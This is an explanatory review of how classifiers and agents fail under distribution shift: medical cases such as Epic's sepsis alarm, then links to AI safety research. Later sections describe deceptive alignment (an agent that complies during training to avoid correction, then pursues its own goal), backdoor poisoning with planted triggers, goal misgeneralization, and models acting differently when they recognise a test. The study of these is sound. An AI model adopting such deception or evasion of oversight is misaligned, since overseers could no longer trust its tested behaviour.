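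A shift in the data can affect groups differently, so equal error rates at one hospital may not hold at another. One network, trained on X-rays from Stanford to recognize images with no disease, wrongly cleared sick men and women at almost equal rates there. On X-rays from Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

When no data from the new hospital were available, the best approach was to choose the networks whose features contained the least information about patients' demographic group. On average, these networks had smaller gaps outside Boston than the networks with the smallest gaps in Boston. DANN, which removes such information, had the smallest average gap of the six training methods. It had done badly on the Camelyon17 tumour slides, so a method that fails to raise accuracy at a new hospital may still help reduce these gaps.

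### A sepsis alarm, before and after local training

In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. The first version used the same coefficients everywhere, so each hospital relied on the model being robust to differences between its own data and the training data.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis.

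Part of the difference came from the labels. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model could do well on that test by predicting what doctors were about to do. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after treatment began. This resembles concept shift, because the same patient record can have different labels under the two definitions.

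Across nine hospitals, the Epic sepsis model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUC in outside tests has ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

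In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can train further on their own past records, which is transfer learning. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had trained it on their own records. In the table, the threshold is the score, out of 100, at which the model detects 60% of sepsis cases. The share of visits flagged is calculated from the error rates they report.

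| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold | Visits flagged | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 19% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 15% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 8% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 5% | 20% |

The first version of the sepsis model, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the second had a higher AUC at every site. Local training may not explain the improvement, because the second version is also a different kind of model with a different definition of sepsis, and no site ran it without local training.

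Label shift cannot explain the differences between sites either. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth. On its own, that would make an alert at Michigan more likely to be right, but it was less likely to be right. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins in hospital, among patients with complicated illnesses, than when patients arrive with it. The four locally trained models also differ from one another.

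A hospital with labelled records can train the model and set its own threshold. A hospital with only unlabelled records could adjust the threshold until the model flagged a chosen share of visits, but the share needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 5% to 19%. The corrections for class frequency that need no labels would help only if sepsis patients looked alike at every hospital. A hospital with no usable records would have to borrow both the model and the threshold. Michigan's model would catch fewer than 60% of cases at a threshold of 35.

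Even labels from the hospital itself can be unreliable once the alarm is running. In this study, the definition of sepsis requires a clinician to have ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, it can contribute to the same label used to judge whether it was correct. Wong and colleagues think a large effect is unlikely, since sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels and staff at all four sites were already used to alerts from the first version. The AUCs also exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases in which patients met the definition within an hour of evaluation and before a blood count was available.

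Even after local training, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

### Eye screening and the photographs it rejects

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, kept most of its accuracy in use. In an earlier study of archived Thai photographs, it had caught 95.0% of sight-threatening cases in one round of screening and 90.1% in the next. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) then tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system caught 91.4% of such cases, while the specialists who checked the same images caught 84.8%. Each correctly cleared about 95% of patients without the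 condition.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The system does not grade photographs below a set quality. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) that in poorly lit rooms the system rejected more than a fifth of photographs. Those patients had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

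Google changed the procedure instead of retraining the network. Eye specialists began reviewing the rejected photographs alongside the patients' records, so that only patients who needed a referral had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

A system that rejects poor images is a practical version of the learner Klivans and colleagues studied in theory, which may refuse to return a classifier. Rejecting poor images protects accuracy on the rest but burdens patients and staff, and accuracy on graded photographs does not measure that burden.

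A deep learning system used to screen for diabetic retinopathy in India also rejected many photographs as ungradable. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the system after it had screened about 600,000 patients, using ophthalmologists' grades for 4,537 randomly sampled photographs from 45 sites. Among gradable photographs, the system caught 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the others. It underrated four severe cases but still referred those patients. However, it rejected 20.9% of photographs, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists. For patients over 60, the system rejected 32.5%.

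These accuracy figures may be somewhat too high, because the sample included only photographs on which all three graders agreed. Borderline images are probably harder to agree on and harder to classify.

### Monitoring when labels arrive late

Random sampling of this kind gives a hospital current labels, but few for severe cases, where it needs them most. Brant and colleagues' programme sampled about 400 photographs a quarter, which yields around 13 severe cases at the rates they found. If the share of severe cases the system detected fell from 97% to 85%, a quarterly sample would contain only one or two more misses than before, too few to distinguish from chance.

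Checks on the inputs are faster and need no labels. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms, most of which outline organs or process images. The clinic's software compares scanner settings and patient demographics with those in the development data and sends an alert when, for example, a new scanner model appears. For three algorithms, staff routinely correct the outlines by hand, and the corrected outlines serve as labels.

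Two of the failures were interruptions in service rather than losses of accuracy. One algorithm stopped receiving scans after someone changed the description attached to them, and the team updated the routing rules. Another stopped after a change to the clinic's computer systems, and the team withdrew it because a different model could do the same job. A weekly count of how often each algorithm ran revealed both problems.

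An alert about changed inputs doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen, and checks on inputs can miss concept shift entirely. When a classifier takes over a task, people may stop producing some of the labels needed to check it. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that if radiologists no longer read the X-rays that software calls normal, the two readings can't be compared as usual. It suggests that radiologists should still read a random selection of these X-rays.

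When accuracy falls, retraining is not always the right response. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) advises finding the cause before retraining, and agreeing in advance how low performance can go before a laboratory suspends the classifier. The cause can be hard to find. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) saw a COVID-19 classifier's AUC fall from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of X-rays from the same institution, collected over a longer period. They tried retraining and fine-tuning on the second set. They also re-split the first set 200 times, because the original score might have depended on a lucky split.

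### How common failure is

Published cases can't show how often deployed classifiers fail, because hospitals choose which classifiers to test and which results to publish. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a systematic review, found that specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell by as much as 24% at outside hospitals. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients caught, stayed above 85% in most tests. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse over time, but warns against reading this as the share of pathology products that will get worse.

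A better estimate would require results from hospitals that had no particular reason to suspect a problem, and many of these have never checked for one. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce prediction tools without testing them on their own patients, and Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't require external validation. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

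## Conceptual analysis: does AI safety mean the same thing by robustness?

A sepsis model that misses two thirds of cases does more harm if its users don't realize it is failing. AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, therefore requires more than accuracy after a shift. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which proposed five research problems about accidents in machine learning, gives the example of speech recognizers trained on clean recordings, which perform badly on noisy speech and are often highly confident in their mistakes. It also describes a cleaning robot that learned its job on factory floors. In an office, the robot might use chemicals that are too harsh or try to wash a pet with soap.

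The paper sets two conditions for a model that is trained on one distribution and run on another. The model should often perform well, and it should detect when it is performing badly, ideally so that it can act cautiously or ask a human.

Target error, the usual measure in adaptation, covers only the first condition. In a hypothetical example, detectors A and B each classify 1,000 patches. A makes 50 errors and flags no patches. B makes 150 errors but flags 200 patches for a pathologist, including 140 of its errors. B's error rate is three times A's, but only 10 of its errors go unchecked, compared with 50 of A's, so B is safer if the pathologist has time to check all 200 flagged patches.

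The second condition also changes which assumptions are acceptable. Reweighting assumes covariate shift, which nobody can confirm without target labels. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats this as a particular problem for safety because a system could fail silently if the assumption is false. One alternative it discusses is *unsupervised risk estimation*, which estimates a model's error rate from unlabelled target inputs. This could work even where accurate prediction is hopeless, since the estimator would only have to report a high error rate. But so far, few label-free methods have even ranked models well on the Camelyon17 tumour slides.

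### Skills that carry over and objectives that don't

A system could also keep all its skills after a shift and use them for the wrong purpose. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard vocabulary for this. An *optimizer* is a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on some objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer, and its *base objective* is the loss or reward the programmers chose. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, the network's objective is called the *mesa-objective*. *Inner alignment* means that the mesa-objective matches the base objective, and *outer alignment* means that the base objective matches what the programmers want.

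Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so the agent earns the same reward whether it learns to "reach a door" or "reach something red". In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, an agent that learned the first objective goes to a door, while one that learned the second competently makes its way to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call the second agent *pseudo-aligned*.

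The success rate in the new maze would not distinguish this agent from one that keeps bumping into walls. The difference matters for safety because a competent agent with the wrong objective can do more damage than a clumsy one. Safety writers disagree on whether to call this a failure of robustness. Hubinger and colleagues call it one, while *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates robustness under changed conditions from having an appropriate objective.

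The worst case that Hubinger and colleagues describe is *deceptive alignment*, which they illustrate with another small example. An agent runs five times, twice in training and three times afterwards. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. It knows that going to B in training would lead to a correction that makes it always go to A. It would therefore reach B only once by going there immediately, but three times by going to A twice and waiting for training to end. This strategy requires an objective that extends beyond the current run, some knowledge of the training process, and an expectation that the threat of correction will end.

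### Two kinds of link

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), is the most direct attempt to join the two fields. They pair specific causes of distribution shift with specific safety issues and claim two kinds of link. In the weaker kind, methods for a type of shift also serve a safety goal. For example, Group DRO lowers the error of the worst group, which tends to even out error rates between groups. Equality isn't its objective, though, since error rates of 5% and 9% score better than 10% and 10%. In the stronger kind, the shift and the safety issue "can be formally reduced to each other", which would let researchers use methods from either field in the other. In their conclusion, they say more cautiously that such pairs have closely related definitions.

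In mathematics, one problem reduces to another if every case of the first can be rewritten as a case of the second, so solving the second also solves the first. Three of the pairs are close enough to classifiers to test against this definition.

### Environmental change and inner alignment

Liu and colleagues' term for the kind of shift that exposes spurious correlations is *environmental change*. Let $\epsilon_e(\Phi)$ be the lowest error that any classifier can reach in domain $e$ from the features $\Phi(X)$ alone. Environmental change requires a content feature $C$ and an environmental feature $Z$ such that

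$$\epsilon_e(C)\approx\epsilon_e(X)\quad\text{and}\quad P(Y\mid C,e)=P(Y\mid C,e')\quad\text{for all domains } e,e',$$

$$\text{but}\quad P(Y\mid Z,e)\neq P(Y\mid Z,e')\quad\text{for some pair of domains.}$$

Waterbirds fits the definition, with the bird as $C$ and the background as $Z$. Colored MNIST fits less easily. Colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does, so the digit fails the first condition unless "≈" is read very loosely. The definition covers cases where ignoring the spurious feature barely lowers source accuracy, but not those where robustness and source accuracy conflict.

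Liu and colleagues connect this with inner alignment by interpreting "predict $Y$ from $X$" as the base objective and "predict $Y$ through $Z$" as the mesa-objective. On this reading, a classifier that relies on the background has the wrong objective, which becomes apparent when the background changes.

A mesa-objective is an objective a network uses to search over its possible outputs, and Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers generally don't do this kind of search. They compare this with a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without optimizing for anything. A bird classifier that relies on the background has learned a bad feature, but it has no objective of its own that could be misaligned.

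The maze agent is a better match, with "door" as $C$ and "red" as $Z$. But every door in training was red, so an invariance method such as IRM would have no variation to learn from. Someone would first have to build mazes with blue doors, and ordinary training on those mazes might be enough.

The reduction also fails in the other direction. In the two-corner example, A is the right destination in all five runs. No feature's relationship with the right answer changes, so there is no environmental change by the definition above. The agent behaves differently in the third run only because training is over.

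For this pair, Liu and colleagues argue only for the weaker link, that methods against spurious correlations can contribute to inner alignment. One of their examples is a driving agent that learns to associate traffic jams with light because it trains where jams occur only in daytime. Their claim seems right for failures of this type, but it is unclear how much these methods would help, since those designed to find invariant features have rarely beaten ordinary training even on image classifiers.

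### Environmental change and backdoor poisoning

In a *backdoor poisoning attack*, someone tampers with the training data so that a chosen pattern, the *trigger*, makes the classifier return a chosen class. Adversarial attacks of the kind discussed earlier alter only the inputs of a finished classifier. Write $T(x,z)$ for input $x$ with trigger $z$ inserted, $z=0$ for no trigger, and $y_t$ for the attacker's target class. In Liu and colleagues' definition, the attacker wants the trained classifier $f$ to score high on both

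$$P\big(f(X)=Y\mid Z=0\big)\quad\text{and}\quad P\big(f(T(X,Z))=y_t\mid Y\neq y_t,\ Z\neq 0\big).$$

The first is accuracy on clean data, which keeps the attack from being noticed, and the second is the attack's success rate.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 training patches contain tumour. An attacker picks 50 patches at random, adds a small white square to each and labels them all "normal". Every patch with a square is now labelled normal in the poisoned data, but in reality half of such patches would be normal, because a square has nothing to do with tumours. The square's relationship with the label differs between the two domains, so it meets the condition for $Z$.

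The condition on $C$ is harder to meet. About 25 of the 50 patches really contain tumour, so 5% of tumour patches in the poisoned data are labelled "normal", compared with none in reality. This changes $P(Y\mid C)$ slightly, but the definition requires it to stay the same. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker adds squares only to patches that really are normal and leaves their labels unchanged. The tissue then determines the label in both domains, and the conditions hold exactly. Poisoning therefore reduces to environmental change for clean-label attacks, and approximately so for other attacks if the attacker poisons few examples. A classifier that used only the tissue would be immune to both.

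Treating a background as a backdoor trigger works less well. Every photograph has a background, so there is no equivalent of an image without a trigger, and nobody chose the background to cause errors. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) treats robustness to distribution shift as a problem that researchers have mostly studied without an adversary, and discusses adversarial threats together with security. The distinction matters in practice because an attacker who knows the defence can choose a different trigger to evade it, which doesn't happen with natural backgrounds.

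The methods also don't transfer as easily as the definitions suggest. Liu and colleagues describe Just Train Twice, a method for reducing reliance on spurious features. It trains a simple model, then a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. On the poisoned slides, a first model that had learned the tissue but not yet the square would get the 25 mislabelled tumours wrong. The second stage would then give extra weight to the examples that teach the backdoor.

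Defences against poisoning could backfire on Waterbirds in a similar way. Many flag a small number of training examples that stand out, for instance by their loss or the network's activations. On Waterbirds, these are likely to include the 56 waterbirds on land, and deleting them would remove the main evidence that the background is unreliable.

Some methods do carry over in principle. One defence that Liu and colleagues cite first trains a biased model to capture the trigger, then trains a clean model on features independent of it. This assumes that networks learn the trigger before the content, whereas Just Train Twice failed because the network learned the content first. Whether a method carries over therefore depends on how common the misleading feature is and how quickly a network learns it, neither of which is part of the definitions.

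### Unseen classes and uncertainty

In *open-set label shift*, the target contains a class that never occurs in the source, and the other classes look the same as before:

$$P(Y=y\mid S)=0,\quad P(Y=y\mid T)>0\quad\text{for some class } y,$$

$$P(X\mid Y=y',S)=P(X\mid Y=y',T)\quad\text{for every class } y' \text{ in the source.}$$

A classifier trained on cats and dogs has to label a monkey as one or the other. Liu and colleagues pair this problem with *predictive uncertainty quantification*, which they define as deriving a score $u$ from the classifier's outputs for each input, with a higher score indicating less certainty. The usual method is to reject any input whose score is above a threshold.

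Open-set label shift is a relation between two distributions, while uncertainty quantification is a procedure whose definition doesn't require accurate scores. The main question is whether a good uncertainty score would solve the problem of unseen classes.

A detector's uncertainty score doesn't necessarily show whether an input is unfamiliar. If the score is entropy, a borderline image patch to which the detector assigns equal probabilities of tumour and normal scores 0.69, the highest possible with two classes. A patch with some other disease may share a feature with tumours and get a tumour probability of 95%, for an entropy of 0.20. Rejecting patches with entropy above 0.5 would exclude the ordinary patch and accept the unfamiliar one. Both scores could come from a detector whose probabilities are perfectly calibrated on the source data, because that data contains no examples of the other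 disease.

A score that measures how unusual the input looks has a different weakness. If the fourth hospital uses a new stain, every patch looks unusual, including those the detector would classify correctly. Open-set label shift excludes this case by definition, since it requires the known classes to look the same in both domains, but a hospital can't assume they will.

Solving the problem doesn't require an uncertainty score either. Liu and colleagues describe PULSE, a method that directly learns to separate familiar classes from new ones. It uses *positive and unlabelled learning*, which combines examples known to belong to one category with a mixed, unlabelled set. They report that it does better than thresholds on scores. PULSE is a domain adaptation method because it needs unlabelled inputs from the target, so the fourth hospital could use it but the manufacturer couldn't.

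Even a good detector of new classes produces many false alarms when those classes are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patches contain a disease that was absent from training, and the detector flags 9 of them along with 5% of the rest. It flags about 59 patches, and about 15% of those show the new disease. Lowering the threshold catches more of the new cases but also sends more ordinary patches to the pathologist.

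### What adaptation takes for granted

Domain adaptation assumes that a target distribution exists, that each target input has a correct label, and that average error is a sensible measure of success. Each assumption is reasonable for a classifier of tumour slides but doubtful for some of the systems that worry safety researchers.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a system that acts can change the situations it will meet, even if the rules of the environment stay fixed. The target distribution then depends on the system, so replacing the system with a better one changes the distribution on which the replacement should be judged. Classifiers can have a mild version of this problem, for example when a sepsis alert prompts the clinical orders that later count as evidence of sepsis.

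Average error is also a poor measure of rare disasters. Suppose a system causes a disaster on 1 in 100,000 inputs. This adds 0.001 percentage points to its error rate, and a test on 10,000 inputs has a 90% chance of including no disasters. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 inputs without a disaster, all drawn from the distribution of interest. None of the benchmarks for distribution shift was designed to measure failures this rare.

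Other inputs have no agreed right answer, unlike the monkey, whose correct label is just missing from the list. If programmers and users disagree about what a system should do in a new situation, no amount of target data will settle the question. This is a problem of outer alignment, and the error rate $R_T$ is undefined until somebody resolves the disagreement.

Finally, a test is informative only if the system would behave the same way outside it. Testers therefore need *evaluation invariance*, which means that the system behaves consistently whether or not it takes the situation to be a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports on Anthropic's automated audit of its language model Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for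 Opus 5.5.

### Extending the older framework

A defender of unification can reply that researchers on distribution shift gave up most of these assumptions long ago. The worst-case objective $\min_h\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}R_Q(h)$ has no single fixed target distribution, and the loss $\ell$ doesn't have to weight all mistakes equally. If an ordinary error has a loss of 1 and a disaster has a loss of a million, disasters on 1 in 100,000 inputs add 10 to the average loss, while ordinary errors on 5% of inputs add 0.05. The objection about averages is then an objection to counting all errors equally.

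Abstention fits in just as easily. Let the classifier answer "don't know" at a cost $c$, while a wrong answer costs 1. The expected cost of answering is the probability of being wrong, so the best rule is to abstain whenever

$$1-\max_k P(Y=k\mid x) > c.$$

When abstaining carries a penalty of $c=0.1$ and an error carries a penalty of 1, the optimal classifier answers only if its best guess is at least 90% likely to be right. Klivans and colleagues apply the same idea to whole datasets, with learners that can reject a new domain. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists transfer learning and importance weighting among the relevant tools, so safety researchers have drawn on research into distribution shift from early on.

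In adaptation theory, a system that recognizes tests acts as a domain classifier that separates tests from use. If it never confuses the two, half the divergence between them is 1, and good test results guarantee nothing about use. If inputs have exactly the same distribution in tests and in use, the system's average behaviour must also be the same. Testers can therefore try to make tests more realistic, though one remaining clue is enough for the system to recognize a test.

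This reply shows that one formalism can state most of what safety researchers want. It is less convincing as an argument that the problems are the same, because the formula leaves the hard parts to whoever fills it in. Somebody has to specify $\mathcal{U}$, and the inputs that cause disasters are often ones that nobody thought to include. Assigning the correct loss to disasters doesn't reduce the 300,000 inputs needed to measure how often they happen. The abstention rule needs the true probability $P(Y=k\mid x)$ in the target domain, and a speech recognizer that is confidently wrong about noisy recordings estimates it badly. Setting a very low penalty for abstention avoids errors only because the system then never answers.

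Abstaining also has to be safe. A pathologist can read the slides that a detector rejects, but a system that controls a power grid may have no time to ask anyone, and leaving the controls alone may be the wrong action. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests borrowing from *reachability analysis*, which restricts a system to actions after which a known cautious policy can always bring it back to a safe state. This requires a model of each action's consequences, which a classifier and its error rate don't provide.

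## Experiments on learned goals and safety classifiers under shift

Hubinger and colleagues described a hypothetical maze agent that learned to reach red objects instead of doors. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the same kind of failure in real training runs. In *goal misgeneralization*, as the paper calls it, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what earned its reward.

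### A coin that moves

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with *reinforcement learning*, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. The coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end in training, but could be anywhere the agent could reach in the test levels. There, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

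The success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent has learned to seek the coin. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment, and its agent touched the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A script that only moved or jumped to the right touched it in 55.5%, because the coin is often on the way. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) made the coin invisible, and its agent's score hardly changed.

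Slightly varying the coin's position in training helped a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often, and more randomization helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, training with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near one corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large region in training.

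### Where the comparison with classifiers holds

In CoinRun, the right-hand end of the level acts as a spurious feature. It predicts the reward perfectly in training, so training does not favour going to the coin over going to the right-hand end. Shah and colleagues also apply the idea of misgeneralized goals to classifiers. They interpret the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained as having the misgeneralized goal of detecting the hospital.

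Counterexamples help in both cases, but it is less clear how many are needed. Waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the Waterbirds training images, similar to the 2% of counterexamples in CoinRun, yet classifiers trained in the ordinary way still do badly on them, possibly because a network can memorize 56 photographs more easily than 2,000 levels.

The comparison breaks down over competence. A bird classifier that relies on the background returns a wrong label, and that is all it does. The CoinRun agent carries out a long series of well-chosen actions that take it to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues make this precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward function $R$, and the other is that it was following some fixed rule $d$ for reacting to what it sees:

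$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ is the prior probability of each. Goal misgeneralization means that reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is, on average, the larger of the two. On scripted paths through a small grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability of goal pursuit to paths that led to the goal's old position, and 7% to paths that mostly wandered at random. The sums quickly become intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the evidence is how the agents behave.

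It is unclear whether the CoinRun agent has a single goal. Its network has an *actor*, which picks actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got that far. The critic had learned something like "reach the wall" and the actor something like "go right". Langosco and colleagues don't claim that either part searches for plans that serve an internal objective, so the experiment shows a failure that looks like inner misalignment but doesn't show that such a search caused it.

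### Adaptation and worst-case training for agents

Armstrong and colleagues tried what amounts to domain adaptation. Their agent explored 50 test levels without receiving any reward. Aligned AI's ACE algorithm compared the agent's images from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for touching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. A person looked at a typical image for each and chose the correct function. After further training on that function, the agent reached the coin in 71.7% of test levels. An agent trained on the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, reached it in 65.4%.

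This resembles the case in adaptation theory where a single labelled target example is enough to choose between two possible labellings. But the result comes from one company's test of its own proprietary method on one game. Armstrong and colleagues also give no result for an agent trained with true rewards on the test levels, so it is hard to tell how much of the possible improvement 71.7% represents.

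Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, took the worst-case approach familiar from domain generalization. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the right and wrong goals come apart in a share $\alpha$ of training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return can leave the wrong goal in place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore train the agent $\pi$ to minimize its worst *regret*, the gap between the best possible return $V$ in a level $\theta$ and its own:

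$$\min_\pi\max_\theta\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)\Big].$$

Subtracting the best possible return keeps unsolvable levels from dominating the objective. An agent within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is provably also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return under any mixture of the levels.

The training program estimates the agent's regret on many levels and replays those where it is high. In a maze with cheese usually in the corner, ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. The regret-based methods needed at most 1% of levels to have the cheese elsewhere. In another game, where the agent collects keys to open chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible return poorly. If none of the original training levels distinguished the intended goal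 from the one the agent might learn instead, the methods could succeed only if the program could create such levels by editing others.

These results are better than those of worst-case training on DomainBed, but the problem is also easier because the designer can generate new levels and the reward is correct in all of them. A manufacturer of tumour detectors can't generate correctly labelled slides from future hospitals.

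### Goals that survive further training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied transfer learning in agents. They trained 12 agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, then trained copies of each to reach another object. They tested all 108 resulting agents on 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they gave every object a score, fitted to the agent's choices on three quarters of the pairs. These scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between two objects.

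Preferences for features of the first goal persisted after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked those features. If the two goals shared a feature, the preference for it grew stronger, which limited the preference for the new feature. Laboratories usually want an encoder to retain what it learned in pretraining when they fine-tune it, but a goal that persists in the same way could be one that later training was supposed to replace.

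Brown and Young's agents tended to generalize by shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an agent trained to reach a yellow line. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The feature an agent follows evidently depends on details of its training, and in this case the reward does not determine which choice is correct.

### Spurious patterns in language-model training

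*Post-training* teaches language models to give useful answers. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three post-training methods after planting spurious patterns in 10% or 90% of the examples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour the better answer in each pair, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from answers marked as good or bad.

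The experiments used three Llama models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and nine datasets, and produced 162 trained models. The table gives average accuracy with 10% of the data affected, then with 90%.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: good answers contain certain words | 55.1%, 56.7% | 77.5%, 78.1% | 80.2%, 80.7% |
| Arithmetic: every correct result is between 1 and 5 | 53.8%, 64.3% | 78.7%, 77.9% | 80.0%, 75.1% |
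| Questions about a text: good answers contain a date | 39.9%, 42.3% | 31.1%, 30.2% | 30.4%, 31.7% |
| Questions about a text: good answers come from late in the text | 43.9%, 32.0% | 30.5%, 30.1% | 30.2%, 29.0% |
| Questions about a text: the good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5%, 10.8% | 30.9%, 28.4% | 30.7%, 20.0% |

Superfluous words and dates barely reduced accuracy, but the models may still have learned the pattern, because an answer with a needless date can still be correct. The spurious feature here is part of the answer, whereas in a classifier it is part of the input and can change the predicted class. The largest loss came from training SFT models mostly on "no answer", which is closer to an extreme change in class frequencies than to a misleading feature.

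Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are more robust in arithmetic. These methods were more accurate than SFT at both rates, but with the restricted results their accuracy fell as the pattern became more common, while SFT's rose. The experiment has no clean dataset for comparison, so the difference in accuracy may come from the methods themselves. DPO's accuracy changed by no more than about 3 points on any of the nine datasets, but its learning rate was less than a sixth of SFT's, so it may have learned less overall, including the pattern.

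### Filters for harmful content

Companies also use classifiers to detect harmful requests and answers, and these filters face ordinary shifts in topic. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 of them on eight domains and found that each tended to do well in certain domains. Two Granite Guardian models, for example, did consistently well on human resources, finance and education. This is only indirect evidence about shift, because the filters differ in design and training data.

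Filters also face concept shift whenever a company changes its policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image filters on cases where the same picture requires different decisions under different policies. The filter receives the policy along with the picture, so a policy change can alter the right decision for a picture but not for a given pair of picture and policy. Existing models often recognized risky content but did not follow the changed policy. Training on paired examples at the boundary between decisions helped them follow it.

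### Probes that read a model's activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. Running it takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. The approach resembles linear probing on a frozen encoder, a method that transferred well to tumour slides from a new hospital.

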